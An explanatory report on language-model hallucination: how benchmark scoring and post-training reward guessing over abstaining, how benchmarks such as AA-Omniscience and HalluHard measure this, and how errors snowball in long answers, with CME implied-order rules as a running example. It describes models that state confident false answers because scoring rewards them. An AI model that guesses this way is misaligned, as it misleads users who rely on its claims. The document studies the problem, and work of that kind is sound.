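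A signal tied to the subject as a whole would also be too coarse. Claims about implied orders that can be worked out from the rules use almost the same words as claims that have to be looked up in the exchange's documentation. But a model that can calculate an implied price may have no basis for saying how many such prices the exchange displays.

There is also some reason for optimism, because a signal that Nguyen and colleagues measured for each question often detected that a particular passage lacked the answer. A model might have an equally specific signal for exchange rules it does not know. One could test this by asking the model, in similar vocabulary, for a calculation, a widely published trading rule, a rule that appears on a single CME page and the value of an invented setting. If the model abstained on the invented setting but gave a wrong number for the rare rule, that would match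 the pattern Fan and colleagues found with artworks and papers.

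## Why later training and testing reward guessing

A model can give an answer even when it has some signal that it does not know it. Pretraining pushes models towards filling gaps with plausible detail, and developers use post-training to correct this. But most of the tests they use to judge the result count "I don't know" as a failure. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why models still invent answers, even though many techniques reduce the problem.

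### The expected score of a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including an abstention. Suppose a model has to say how many implied price levels CME publishes, and its best guess has a 15% chance of being right. The expected scores are:

guess: 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0 = 0.15

abstain: 0

If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, guessing is better than abstaining, even with a 1% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response to a question scored this way, because when the list of possible answers is finite and one of them is correct, at least one must have a probability above zero.

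The calculation changes if a wrong answer costs points. Let p be the probability that the best guess is right, and L the penalty for an error:

expected score of a guess = p − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining still scores zero, so a guess is worthwhile only if p is greater than (1 − p) × L. Collecting the terms that contain p gives p × (1 + L) > L, and therefore:

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L)

| Penalty for an error (L) | Threshold for guessing (t) | Expected score of a guess with a 60% chance of being right |
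|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |

A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving t points for an abstention. If t is 0.75, guessing earns more on average than abstaining only when the guess has more than a 75% chance of being right.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift. They also note that OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, but doesn't specify how much worse each is than the one before.

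A penalty also works only if the model can accurately estimate p, its chance of being right. Suppose it estimates 80% when the true chance is 40%. With a penalty of 3, it would guess and lose an average of 1.4 points per question.

### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks that four popular leaderboards used in mid-2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for declining to answer. Two of these, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, are multiple-choice exams without an "I don't know" option. On SWE-bench, a programming test, a faulty fix and a statement that no fix was found both score zero.

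The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. An unhelpful reply scores 3 or 4, and a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6, so a model could still score higher by inventing an answer than by abstaining. Several other benchmarks also use language models to grade answers, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that these graders sometimes accept long, incorrect answers.

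Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Reporting calibration error doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answered every question correctly but stated zero confidence would never hallucinate, yet its calibration error would be 100%.

The review concentrates on benchmarks that are prominent on leaderboards. HELM, one of the projects reviewed, has hundreds of other tests, and some accept an abstention. One describes a Christian and a Muslim who both ran from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say.

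The review shows how these tests score answers, but not how strongly the scores influence developers. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimise for the tests throughout a model's development, including when they choose data and designs. As evidence that the tests matter, they point out that Google and OpenAI publish results on many of the same ones. This makes the argument plausible, but nobody has tested it directly by developing the same model twice under different scoring rules.

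A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how the less reliable model can score higher on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues tested the models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. They first asked the questions without mentioning the scoring, then told the models that only correct answers earn credit, so they should make their best guess.

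| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini is 4.6 percentage points more accurate, but it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. A penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer reverses the ranking, because the two models tie when 16.0 − 20.8L = 20.6 − 76.8L, where L is the penalty.

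With the instruction, GPT-5-mini's share of unanswered questions fell by 61.7 points, but its share of correct answers rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed about the same, roughly 9% of the answers it added were right. Declining to answer was therefore mostly justified, even though it lowered the model's accuracy score.

SimpleQA's questions are harder than those users ordinarily ask. At least one model failed each question during screening, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The article also reports that a Google spokesperson said the benchmark contains incorrect information. The error rates therefore do not show how often either model misleads a typical user. They are more relevant to obscure subjects, where a model also faces many questions it can't answer.

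### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", in which the question states how many points an error or an abstention earns. The model can then guess when a wrong answer loses no points and abstain when it loses many. Under the usual "closed rubric", the model has to infer what the person asking would prefer.

Researchers tested whether an open rubric would encourage developers to adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. In this technique, a model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the first answer is returned, and otherwise the model abstains. Users can do something similar by asking a question repeatedly. The researchers applied the technique to four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions.

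In the table, the score before each arrow is for the ordinary model, and the score after it is for the model with the consistency check. The maximum score is 1.

| Model | Closed rubric, no penalty | Closed rubric, penalty of 1 | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
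| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the error rate is the difference between the two closed-rubric columns. GPT-5 alone was right on 49% of the questions and wrong on 44% (0.49 − 0.05). With the check, it was right on 42% and wrong on 14%. The check removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 correct ones per 100 questions. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see a drop from 49% to 42% and might reject the check.

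Stating the rubric helped even without the check. GPT-5's score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18. When the question said there was no penalty, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more often and its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46. When the rubric was stated, adding the check improved every model's score at every penalty, so developers would no longer have to accept a lower headline score to adopt it.

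In the no-penalty comparison, the question includes an instruction to guess, so abstaining makes no sense. The researchers therefore replaced the consistency check with a prompt that selected the better of the two answers. The improvement in that column shows that a second attempt and a selection step can raise accuracy, but not that abstaining can.

Stating a penalty did not make the models cautious enough. With one exception, they abstained more as the threshold rose. But when the penalty was 3 or 9, all four ordinary models scored below zero, so answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. The models either overestimated their chance of being right or failed to apply the stated threshold.

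The experiment did not train any model with open rubrics, so it doesn't show what that would achieve. Users also rarely state a confidence threshold, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics are closer to real use in this respect. A model could learn to abstain when the question states how answers are scored, and still guess when someone asks about the order queue at CME.

### How post-training can make a model overconfident

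Scoring affects which models and methods developers choose. Post-training also changes a model directly, and at least three of its techniques can encourage guessing.

The problem can begin with the sample answers that developers use for fine-tuning. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on factual questions and varied how many of the answers it could already give. The model learned the unfamiliar answers more slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions it could previously answer. Stopping training early avoided much of this damage, because the model had not yet learned most of the unfamiliar examples.

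A possible explanation is that these examples teach a model to give specific answers that it cannot connect to anything it has stored. Suppose a training example asks how many implied price levels CME publishes and answers "two". If the model has stored this rule, the example reinforces using it, but if not, the model may more easily learn to answer questions about an exchange's settings with a confident number.

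Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that when a fine-tuned model is asked an unfamiliar question, it tends to imitate the answers given to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning examples. A model trained on specific answers to such questions guesses in the same style, while one trained to answer "I don't know" is more likely to abstain. The same example can therefore help one model and harm another, depending on what each has already learned.

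Human ratings can also encourage overconfidence. Developers often ask people to choose between pairs of replies, then train a reward model to predict those choices and score new replies. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined such data in *Relying on the Unreliable* and found that people were biased against replies that expressed uncertainty. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models favoured replies with high stated confidence, regardless of their quality.

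This bias is probably worse for obscure subjects. A rater can recognise a wrong answer about the capital of France, but few raters know whether implied orders have time priority. Raters who can't check a claim can judge little except its clarity and tone, and an invented rule can do well on both.

Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards adds another incentive. The model generates answers to a question, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. In one common method, the program compares each reply's reward with the average for a group of replies to the same question. Suppose that, out of eight replies, two are correct, four are wrong and two say "I don't know":

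| Reply | Right-or-wrong reward | Compared with the average (0.25) | Reward with a penalty of 1 | Compared with the average (−0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +1.25 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |

With right-or-wrong rewards, training discourages each abstention exactly as much as each wrong answer. With the penalty, it encourages abstention and discourages wrong answers more strongly. If none of the eight replies is correct, they all get a right-or-wrong reward of zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. The model most needs to learn to abstain on such questions, while easier ones continue to train it to answer.

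*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) found that standard reinforcement learning could reduce how often models declined to answer unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%. The size of the effect may be different for exchange rules, because a problem that lacks necessary information is different from a fact that a model never stored. But in both cases, training gives the model far more practice at answering than at declining to answer.

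### Training a model to abstain

The simplest remedy is to include training examples in which the model declines to answer. Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which the desired response was to say that the problem couldn't be answered. This largely restored appropriate refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. For factual questions, developers have to test what a particular model knows before they can decide which ones it should answer with "I don't know".

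Another method is to penalise errors during reinforcement learning, as in the last two columns of the table. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a hallucination. It reported 28.9% less hallucination than with ordinary reinforcement learning across four benchmarks of factual knowledge. This reward favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, by the threshold formula, so it would not teach a model the caution that a medical or trading system might need.

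The method also works poorly on a model that never abstains. If all eight replies to a question are wrong, each earns −1 and none scores above the average. Training can reward the model for saying "I don't know" only if it sometimes does so, which is a reason to combine the penalty with examples of abstention.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to state their confidence. They scored each answer 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, then subtracted the squared difference between that score and the stated confidence, q. A correct answer therefore receives a reward of 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong answer receives −q².

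A model can't gain from exaggeration under this rule. If its answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is:

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

This expression is largest when q = p, where it equals p². An answer with a 20% chance of being right earns an average of 0.04 if the model states 20% confidence, but −0.6 if it states 100%. Since p² increases with p, the reward also favors the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues found that this training substantially improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

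A calibrated confidence figure lets users set their own thresholds. Someone preparing a pub quiz might accept an answer at 60%, while a programmer writing software that trades on the answer might want 99%. But the model still has to state a specific answer, and a reader may copy it without the figure. Kalai and colleagues similarly point out that people can ignore low-confidence warnings, and suggest that withholding the answer may be better in many applications.

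All of these methods can make a model decline questions it could have answered correctly. With the consistency check, GPT-5 gave seven fewer correct answers per 100 questions, and GPT-5-mini declined some questions that it answered correctly when forced to guess. Nguyen and colleagues found the same side effect when they strengthened the components that favour abstention. Better detection of missing knowledge can reduce both wrong answers and needless refusals, whereas moving the threshold for answering reduces one but increases the other.

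### How AA-Omniscience measures abstention

AA-Omniscience is one of the few prominent benchmarks that count abstentions separately. The company Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The models answer without tools, so the test measures parametric knowledge. Artificial Analysis reports three figures:

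accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions

index = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The index ranges from −100 to 100 and uses an error penalty of 1, so a guess raises it on average only if the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly.

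According to a copy of the benchmark's page from September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly and had an index of 43. The other figures follow from these:

wrong answers = 67 − 43 = 24% of all questions

questions without a correct answer = 100 − 67 = 33%

hallucination rate = 24 ÷ 33 ≈ 73%

The remaining 9% were abstentions or partial answers. Because Artificial Analysis rounds its published figures, the true hallucination rate could be from about 69% to 77%. About a quarter of the model's answers were wrong. The 73% hallucination rate is higher because it excludes the questions the model answered correctly.

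MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about 1 billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on the same page, at 1%. Under the definition, a model that answers 5% of the questions correctly, gets 1% wrong and abstains on the other 94% has a hallucination rate of 1 ÷ 95, or about 1%, although it is almost useless as a source of facts. MiniCPM5-1B must have abstained or given partial answers on about 99% of the questions it did not get right.

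The hallucination rate also covers different questions for different models. For Claude Fable 5.1, it covers only the one-third of questions that the model failed, probably the hardest ones. For a small model, it covers nearly the whole test. Readers therefore need to consider the rate together with accuracy.

### How far current models abstain

Knowledge and caution have not improved together. When the benchmark launched, only three models scored above zero on the index. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a relatively small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26% or 28% (the announcement gives both figures). The most accurate models tended to guess more. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with an index score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its lead came mostly from its 54% accuracy, since its hallucination rate was 88% (*Independent AI testing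 authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*).

Google's later models abstained much more. The Decoder reports that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points with Gemini 3.1 Pro, to about 50%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (September 2026) puts the new model's rate at 15% and its accuracy at 50%, compared with 55% accuracy for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 40% of all questions with Gemini 3 Pro to about 8% with Argon, while accuracy was four or five points lower than with the two earlier models. These scores can't show whether Argon abstained on questions it could have answered correctly or had stored fewer facts.

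Argon's index of 42 was nearly the same as the 43 of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's largest model, but Astra gave both more correct answers and more wrong ones. It answered 63% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 51%, so it answered about 19% of all questions wrongly. Which model is preferable depends on how heavily errors count. With no penalty for a wrong answer, Astra is 13 points ahead, and Argon overtakes it at a penalty slightly above 1.

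In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1. It removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Most models score lower on the new index because the questions are harder, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

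The following results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the benchmark's current page, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), also by Artificial Analysis. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |
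| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | about 50% | 4% | 46 |

GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate on the new version is 50%. The two Gemini models abstain on most questions they cannot answer, while the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI guess on half or more of them. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have the same index, even though Claude gives about ten times as many wrong answers.

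News reports have confused these figures. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives Carbon a rate of 4.2%, but the benchmark's page lists 11%. The mistake could come from Argon's rate or from the share of all questions that Carbon answers wrongly, since both are close to 4.2%. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon scores highest on the benchmark's index, but Argon has the lowest hallucination rate. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 has overtaken Carbon on Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index, but a lead on that index does not show how often a model guesses.

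The scoring incentives that Kalai and colleagues criticised have begun to change. They cite the "net score", correct answers minus wrong ones, in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report released with the model in 2026. The GPT-5 system card (2025) had already reported SimpleQA errors as well as accuracy. Artificial Analysis now gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a 10% weight in its Intelligence Index. It gives another 5% to how often a model avoids hallucinating on the questions it fails to answer correctly.

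This weighting discourages guessing more than the two percentages suggest. If a is a model's accuracy and H its hallucination rate, one more guess raises its combined score on average only if the chance of being right is above:

1 ÷ (2 × (1 − a) + 1 − H)

For Gemini 4 Carbon, this is 1 ÷ (0.84 + 0.89), or about 58%. A developer who wanted to improve Carbon's position would therefore have no reason to make it guess when it had only a 50% chance of being right. But the two parts together make up 15% of the index, and many of the other tests still give no credit for abstaining.

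For a rarely documented subject, the hallucination rate matters more than the overall share of wrong answers, because the model will know fewer of the answers. Suppose Carbon and Astra each know 20 of 100 exchange rules and hallucinate on the other 80 at the same rates as on the benchmark. Carbon, at 11%, would state about 9 false rules, while Astra, at 50%, would state 40, twice as many as it got right. Carbon's rate could well be higher on exchange rules than on the benchmark, since the questions use familiar financial words that may make a model less likely to abstain.

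## How a long answer moves from fact to invention

Each question in AA-Omniscience asks for a single fact. An explanation of implied orders contains dozens of facts, and a model may know enough to begin it correctly but not enough to finish it. Just before a model produced the first token of its reply, Nguyen and colleagues measured its preference for answering. At that point the model may be right to answer, because it knows the general idea, even if five sentences later it will need an exchange rule it never learned.

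Long answers tend to become less reliable as they go on, for two reasons. Later sentences often need more specific information, which appears in fewer training documents. The model also writes each sentence as a continuation of everything before it, including anything it has invented.

### From a definition to a citation

The following answer makes five claims, each more specific than the last.

> **Constructed example (not the output of any model)**
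>
> "An implied order is one that an exchange derives from orders in related markets. For example, a September offer at 9500 and a December bid at 9450 imply an offer of 50 in the September-December spread. In CME's first-in, first-out futures markets, an ordinary order trades before an implied order at the same price. The market data feed ranks implied orders in a field called ImpliedSourceRank. Section 4.3 of CME's *Implied Matching Handbook* (2019) lists the values of this field."

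| Claim | What a model needs in order to get it right | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The general idea, which exchange pages, patents, academic papers and forum threads all explain | Correct |
| Price of 50 | The definition of a spread, and subtraction | Correct |
| Queue rule | A rule that appears on a few CME pages | Correct |
| Field name | The exact name in a technical specification | Made up for this example |
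| Citation | An exact title, year and section number | Made up for this example |

The more detailed an answer is, the harder it is to get right, because fewer documents contain the correct answer and more wrong answers are plausible. A definition can be worded correctly in many ways. The queue rule has only a few plausible versions, so even a guess has a reasonable chance of being right. A field name has one correct spelling and a practically unlimited number of believable wrong ones.

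The invented name is also partly based on fact. CME does assign priority values to implied orders, and technical specifications often run words together like this. A model that has retained both facts can produce a convincing name without having retained the real one.

If the user had not asked for detail, the answer could have stopped at "the feed publishes implied prices separately", which is correct. When a user asks for the name of the field, that general statement is not enough, and the model has to recall the name, abstain or invent one.

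### How one invention leads to another

A sentence about the values of ImpliedSourceRank has almost no chance of appearing in the constructed answer until the answer mentions that field, after which it is a natural continuation. The text does not show which of the earlier words the model recalled and which it guessed.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named this effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one false claim. ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 could identify 87%. Zhang and colleagues argue that the models made claims they could recognise as false because they had overcommitted to an early mistake.

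Suppose a user asks whether implied bids trade against implied offers at CME, and a model begins with "Yes". The rest of the reply then has to explain how those trades happen, and because they don't happen, the explanation will be false. The same model might reject that explanation if asked about it separately. The researchers designed their questions to produce snowballing, so their results show that it happens but not how common it is in ordinary use.

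The first false claim can also come from the user. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes hallucination to associations between word sequences, and argues that a false premise or a series of wrong answers strengthens the association with a false continuation. In one of its examples, mentioning "Lion King" strengthens the association with "Elton John". A user who asks "Why does CME publish ten implied levels?" likewise gives the model a false number and asks only for reasons.

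### How fast errors accumulate

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how much one unsupported claim raises the chance of another in open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In the smallest, a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the version with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. The chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% in the smaller version to 29% in the larger one.

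For the 8-billion-parameter model, the chance after an unsupported claim is therefore 0.29 × 1.71, or about 50%. If only the preceding claim matters, and p is the chance that the current claim is unsupported, then:

chance for the next claim = 0.29 × (1 − p) + 0.50 × p

About 21% of the claims at the start of this model's answers were unsupported. From there, the formula gives 33% for the next claim, 36% for the one after that, and about 37% for the rest of the answer. This rough calculation suggests that snowballing has a limit, because half of the claims that follow an invention are still supported.

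Some of the clustering may have a simpler cause. An obscure part of the subject may require several difficult claims in a row, and a model could get each of them wrong independently. Chakrabarti found the same clustering in answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. That comparison excludes subjects about which a model knows everything or nothing, but claims within an answer can still differ in difficulty.

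Chakrabarti also estimated how the error rate changed from the beginning of an answer to the end. The table shows the results for the Qwen3 models on LongFact++, a benchmark of long factual answers. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Parameters | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative rise by the end | Unsupported claims at the end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
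| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | about 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | about 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | about 49% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | about 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | about 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | about 28% | 17 |

The largest model made the fewest errors at both the start and the end of the answer, and the 4-billion-parameter model's error rate rose most in percentage points. These figures do not support Chakrabarti's broad conclusion that bigger models are less reliable, which is based on their error rates rising more in relative terms. A relative measure makes any rise from a low starting point look large.

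The evidence is somewhat stronger on FActScore, an older benchmark that splits a long text into small claims and checks each one. The share of unsupported claims rose by about 5 percentage points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 32 points for the 32-billion-parameter one. The smaller model had little room to get worse because 90% of its claims were unsupported at the start, and by the end its error rate was still about twice that of the larger model.

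Error rates change more consistently within an answer than across model sizes. On questions about subjects that people had raised with chatbots, the error rate rose significantly during the answer for 10 of the 11 models tested. For the largest model in the table, claims at the end were about two and a half times as likely to be unsupported as claims at the start. Anyone who checks the opening of a long answer and finds it correct is therefore likely to overestimate the accuracy of the rest.

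### HalluHard's test of long, cited answers

Fan and colleagues released HalluHard in February 2026 to test conversations rather than single replies. It has 950 opening questions: 250 on legal cases, 250 on research, 250 on medical guidelines and 200 on programming. After the model under test answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. This happens twice, so each conversation contains three answers.

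The instructions require the model to cite a source for its factual claims. For law, research and medicine, the researchers used 100 conversations per field and sampled up to five claims from each answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per model and field. An automated judge then searched the web for each cited source, opened the full text where possible, including PDF files, and checked for two kinds of error:

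- A reference failure means that the cited source does not exist or that the model misidentified it. A wrong year is enough.
- A content failure means that the source does not support the claim. Partial support also counts as a failure.

Either failure makes the claim a hallucination. An admission that the model is uncertain or needs to check a source counts as an abstention.

Programming needed a different method because a web search might find nothing about a function defined in the user's own program. The judge instead read the whole answer, looked for invented installation steps, imports and function calls, and counted the answer as a hallucination if it found even one. The programming column below therefore gives a share of answers, while the columns for the other three fields give shares of claims. The published average combines these two measures.

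| Model, without web search | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 46.4% | 79.4% | 72.7% | 36.8% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.8% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 37.2% | 65.6% |
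| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |

Larger and newer models generally did better, but even the best configuration with web search had a rate of about 30%. All these models date from 2025, and developers have since released newer ones.

A true statement fails the test if its citation has the wrong year or refers to a paper about something else, so an average of 60% does not mean that 60% of the model's sentences were false. The questions also come from fields that Fan and colleagues chose for their difficulty. The results are better evidence of how often a model can support a detailed claim than of how often it misleads an ordinary user.

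Models retain the details that identify a paper better than they retain what it says. On the research questions, 28.1% of claims from GPT-5.2 with reasoning had a reference failure and 73.8% had a content failure. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 38.6% and 83.9%. The gap between the two rates means that at least 45% of each model's claims cited a real, correctly identified paper that did not support them.

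Fan and colleagues suggest that this happens because paper titles recur across the web, while detailed findings usually appear only in the paper itself. The same explanation fits programming, where models invented function calls more often than imports or installation steps. A citation is therefore not always the most obscure part of an answer, even though it comes last in the constructed example.

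Differences between programming languages also fit this explanation. Without reasoning, GPT-5 invented something in 28.7% of its answers about Python, compared with 47.3% for R, 62.0% for Elixir and 63.3% for Scala. Python is by far the most widely used of these languages. However, the questions differed between languages, so some of the gap could reflect how difficult the questions were.

### Later turns in a conversation

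In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation continued. Fan and colleagues argue that the models were building on their own earlier mistakes, since the input for each new answer includes the full conversation. As evidence, they measured the share of wrong references from the first answer to a research question that appeared again later. It ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning (16 of 433) to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning (34 of 166).

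These repetitions show that errors can carry over, but they explain only part of the rise. For every model in the count, more than three-quarters of the wrong references never reappeared. An invented reference could still lead to different inventions later, as the made-up field did in the constructed example, and a count of exact repetitions would miss those. Follow-up questions may also require rarer information. Researchers could separate these causes by correcting the first answer in half of the conversations, then asking the same follow-up question in all of them.

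In programming, the rate fell in later turns. Fan and colleagues found that these conversations tended to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to a particular function or error. A request to repair a function usually includes the function, so the model can work from text in the conversation instead of recalling a library's details. A legal follow-up is more likely to need another case. The number of turns therefore probably matters less than whether the next question requires the model to recall new facts.

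In a conversation about implied orders, if the user pastes in a page of CME documentation and asks about one paragraph, the model has the rule it needs. If the user instead keeps asking for exceptions, field names and dates, the model is less likely to have retained each successive answer.

### Why more reasoning can add errors

Users or developers can often set how much a model reasons before it answers. Fan and colleagues varied this setting for the legal questions. The wrong-claim counts in the last column are calculated from the rate and the number of sampled claims.

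| Model and reasoning effort | Hallucination rate | Different sources cited | Claims sampled | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 46.4% | 647 | 1,267 | about 588 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 28.8% | 798 | 1,449 | about 417 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 33.5% | 882 | 1,472 | about 493 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 25.7% | 920 | 1,477 | about 380 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, low | 46.2% | 734 | 1,184 | about 547 |
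| Claude Opus 4.5, medium | 44.7% | 895 | 1,389 | about 621 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 44.8% | 1,073 | 1,454 | about 651 |

Reasoning helped GPT-5.2 considerably, but most of the improvement came with the lowest setting, and the medium setting was worse than the low one. Some of that difference could be chance, because claims from the same conversation are not independent. The rate barely changed for Claude Opus 4.5. Reasoning did not help DeepSeek V3.2 either: its average across the four fields was 75.8% without reasoning and 76.8% with it.

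At high effort, Claude cited 46% more sources than at low effort and made more claims that the judge could check. The error rate stayed almost constant, so the number of wrong claims in the sample rose by about 100. The true increase may be larger, because the researchers sampled at most five claims per answer.

Suppose that each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong. An answer with 10 claims then has a 60% chance of containing no errors (0.95¹⁰), while one with 30 claims has a 21% chance. For the longer answer to be as likely to be error-free as the shorter one, reasoning would have to reduce the error rate per claim to about 1.7%. Later claims are also likely to be harder than the first ones, because a model that has already given the general explanation can add only details.

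Reasoning can also introduce mistakes. The model predicts its answer from text that includes its reasoning, so a rule it recalls wrongly early on can affect everything that follows. The model may also notice the mistake before it answers. Fan and colleagues' results do not separate these effects, but they show that greater effort does not reliably make up for missing information.

### Locating an invention as the model writes it

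Software that could detect the first invented word might stop the model before the invention affected the next sentence. Chakrabarti looked for such a signal by comparing each model's word probabilities with those of a stronger model. For each possible next word, the disagreement is:

δ = ln(model's probability) − ln(stronger model's probability)

Suppose a model has to complete "the number of implied levels is" and gives "two" and "ten" a probability of 50% each, while a stronger model gives them 80% and 20%. Then δ is −0.47 for "two" and 0.92 for "ten". The average, weighted by the first model's probabilities, is 0.22, and the variance is 0.48. Together they account for the average squared disagreement:

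average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

0.53 ≈ 0.05 + 0.48

Chakrabarti calls the variance "risk". In this example the average disagreement is small, but the result depends heavily on which word the model happens to select. If it selects "ten", the false number becomes part of the text on which all later predictions are based.

Entropy is a separate measure of the model's own uncertainty, based on how widely its probabilities spread over possible next words. Computing it does not require a stronger model. In the Qwen3 models, entropy, average disagreement and risk all rose sharply at the first unsupported claim. Entropy then fell halfway back in less than one token, while the other two took 3 to 5 tokens.

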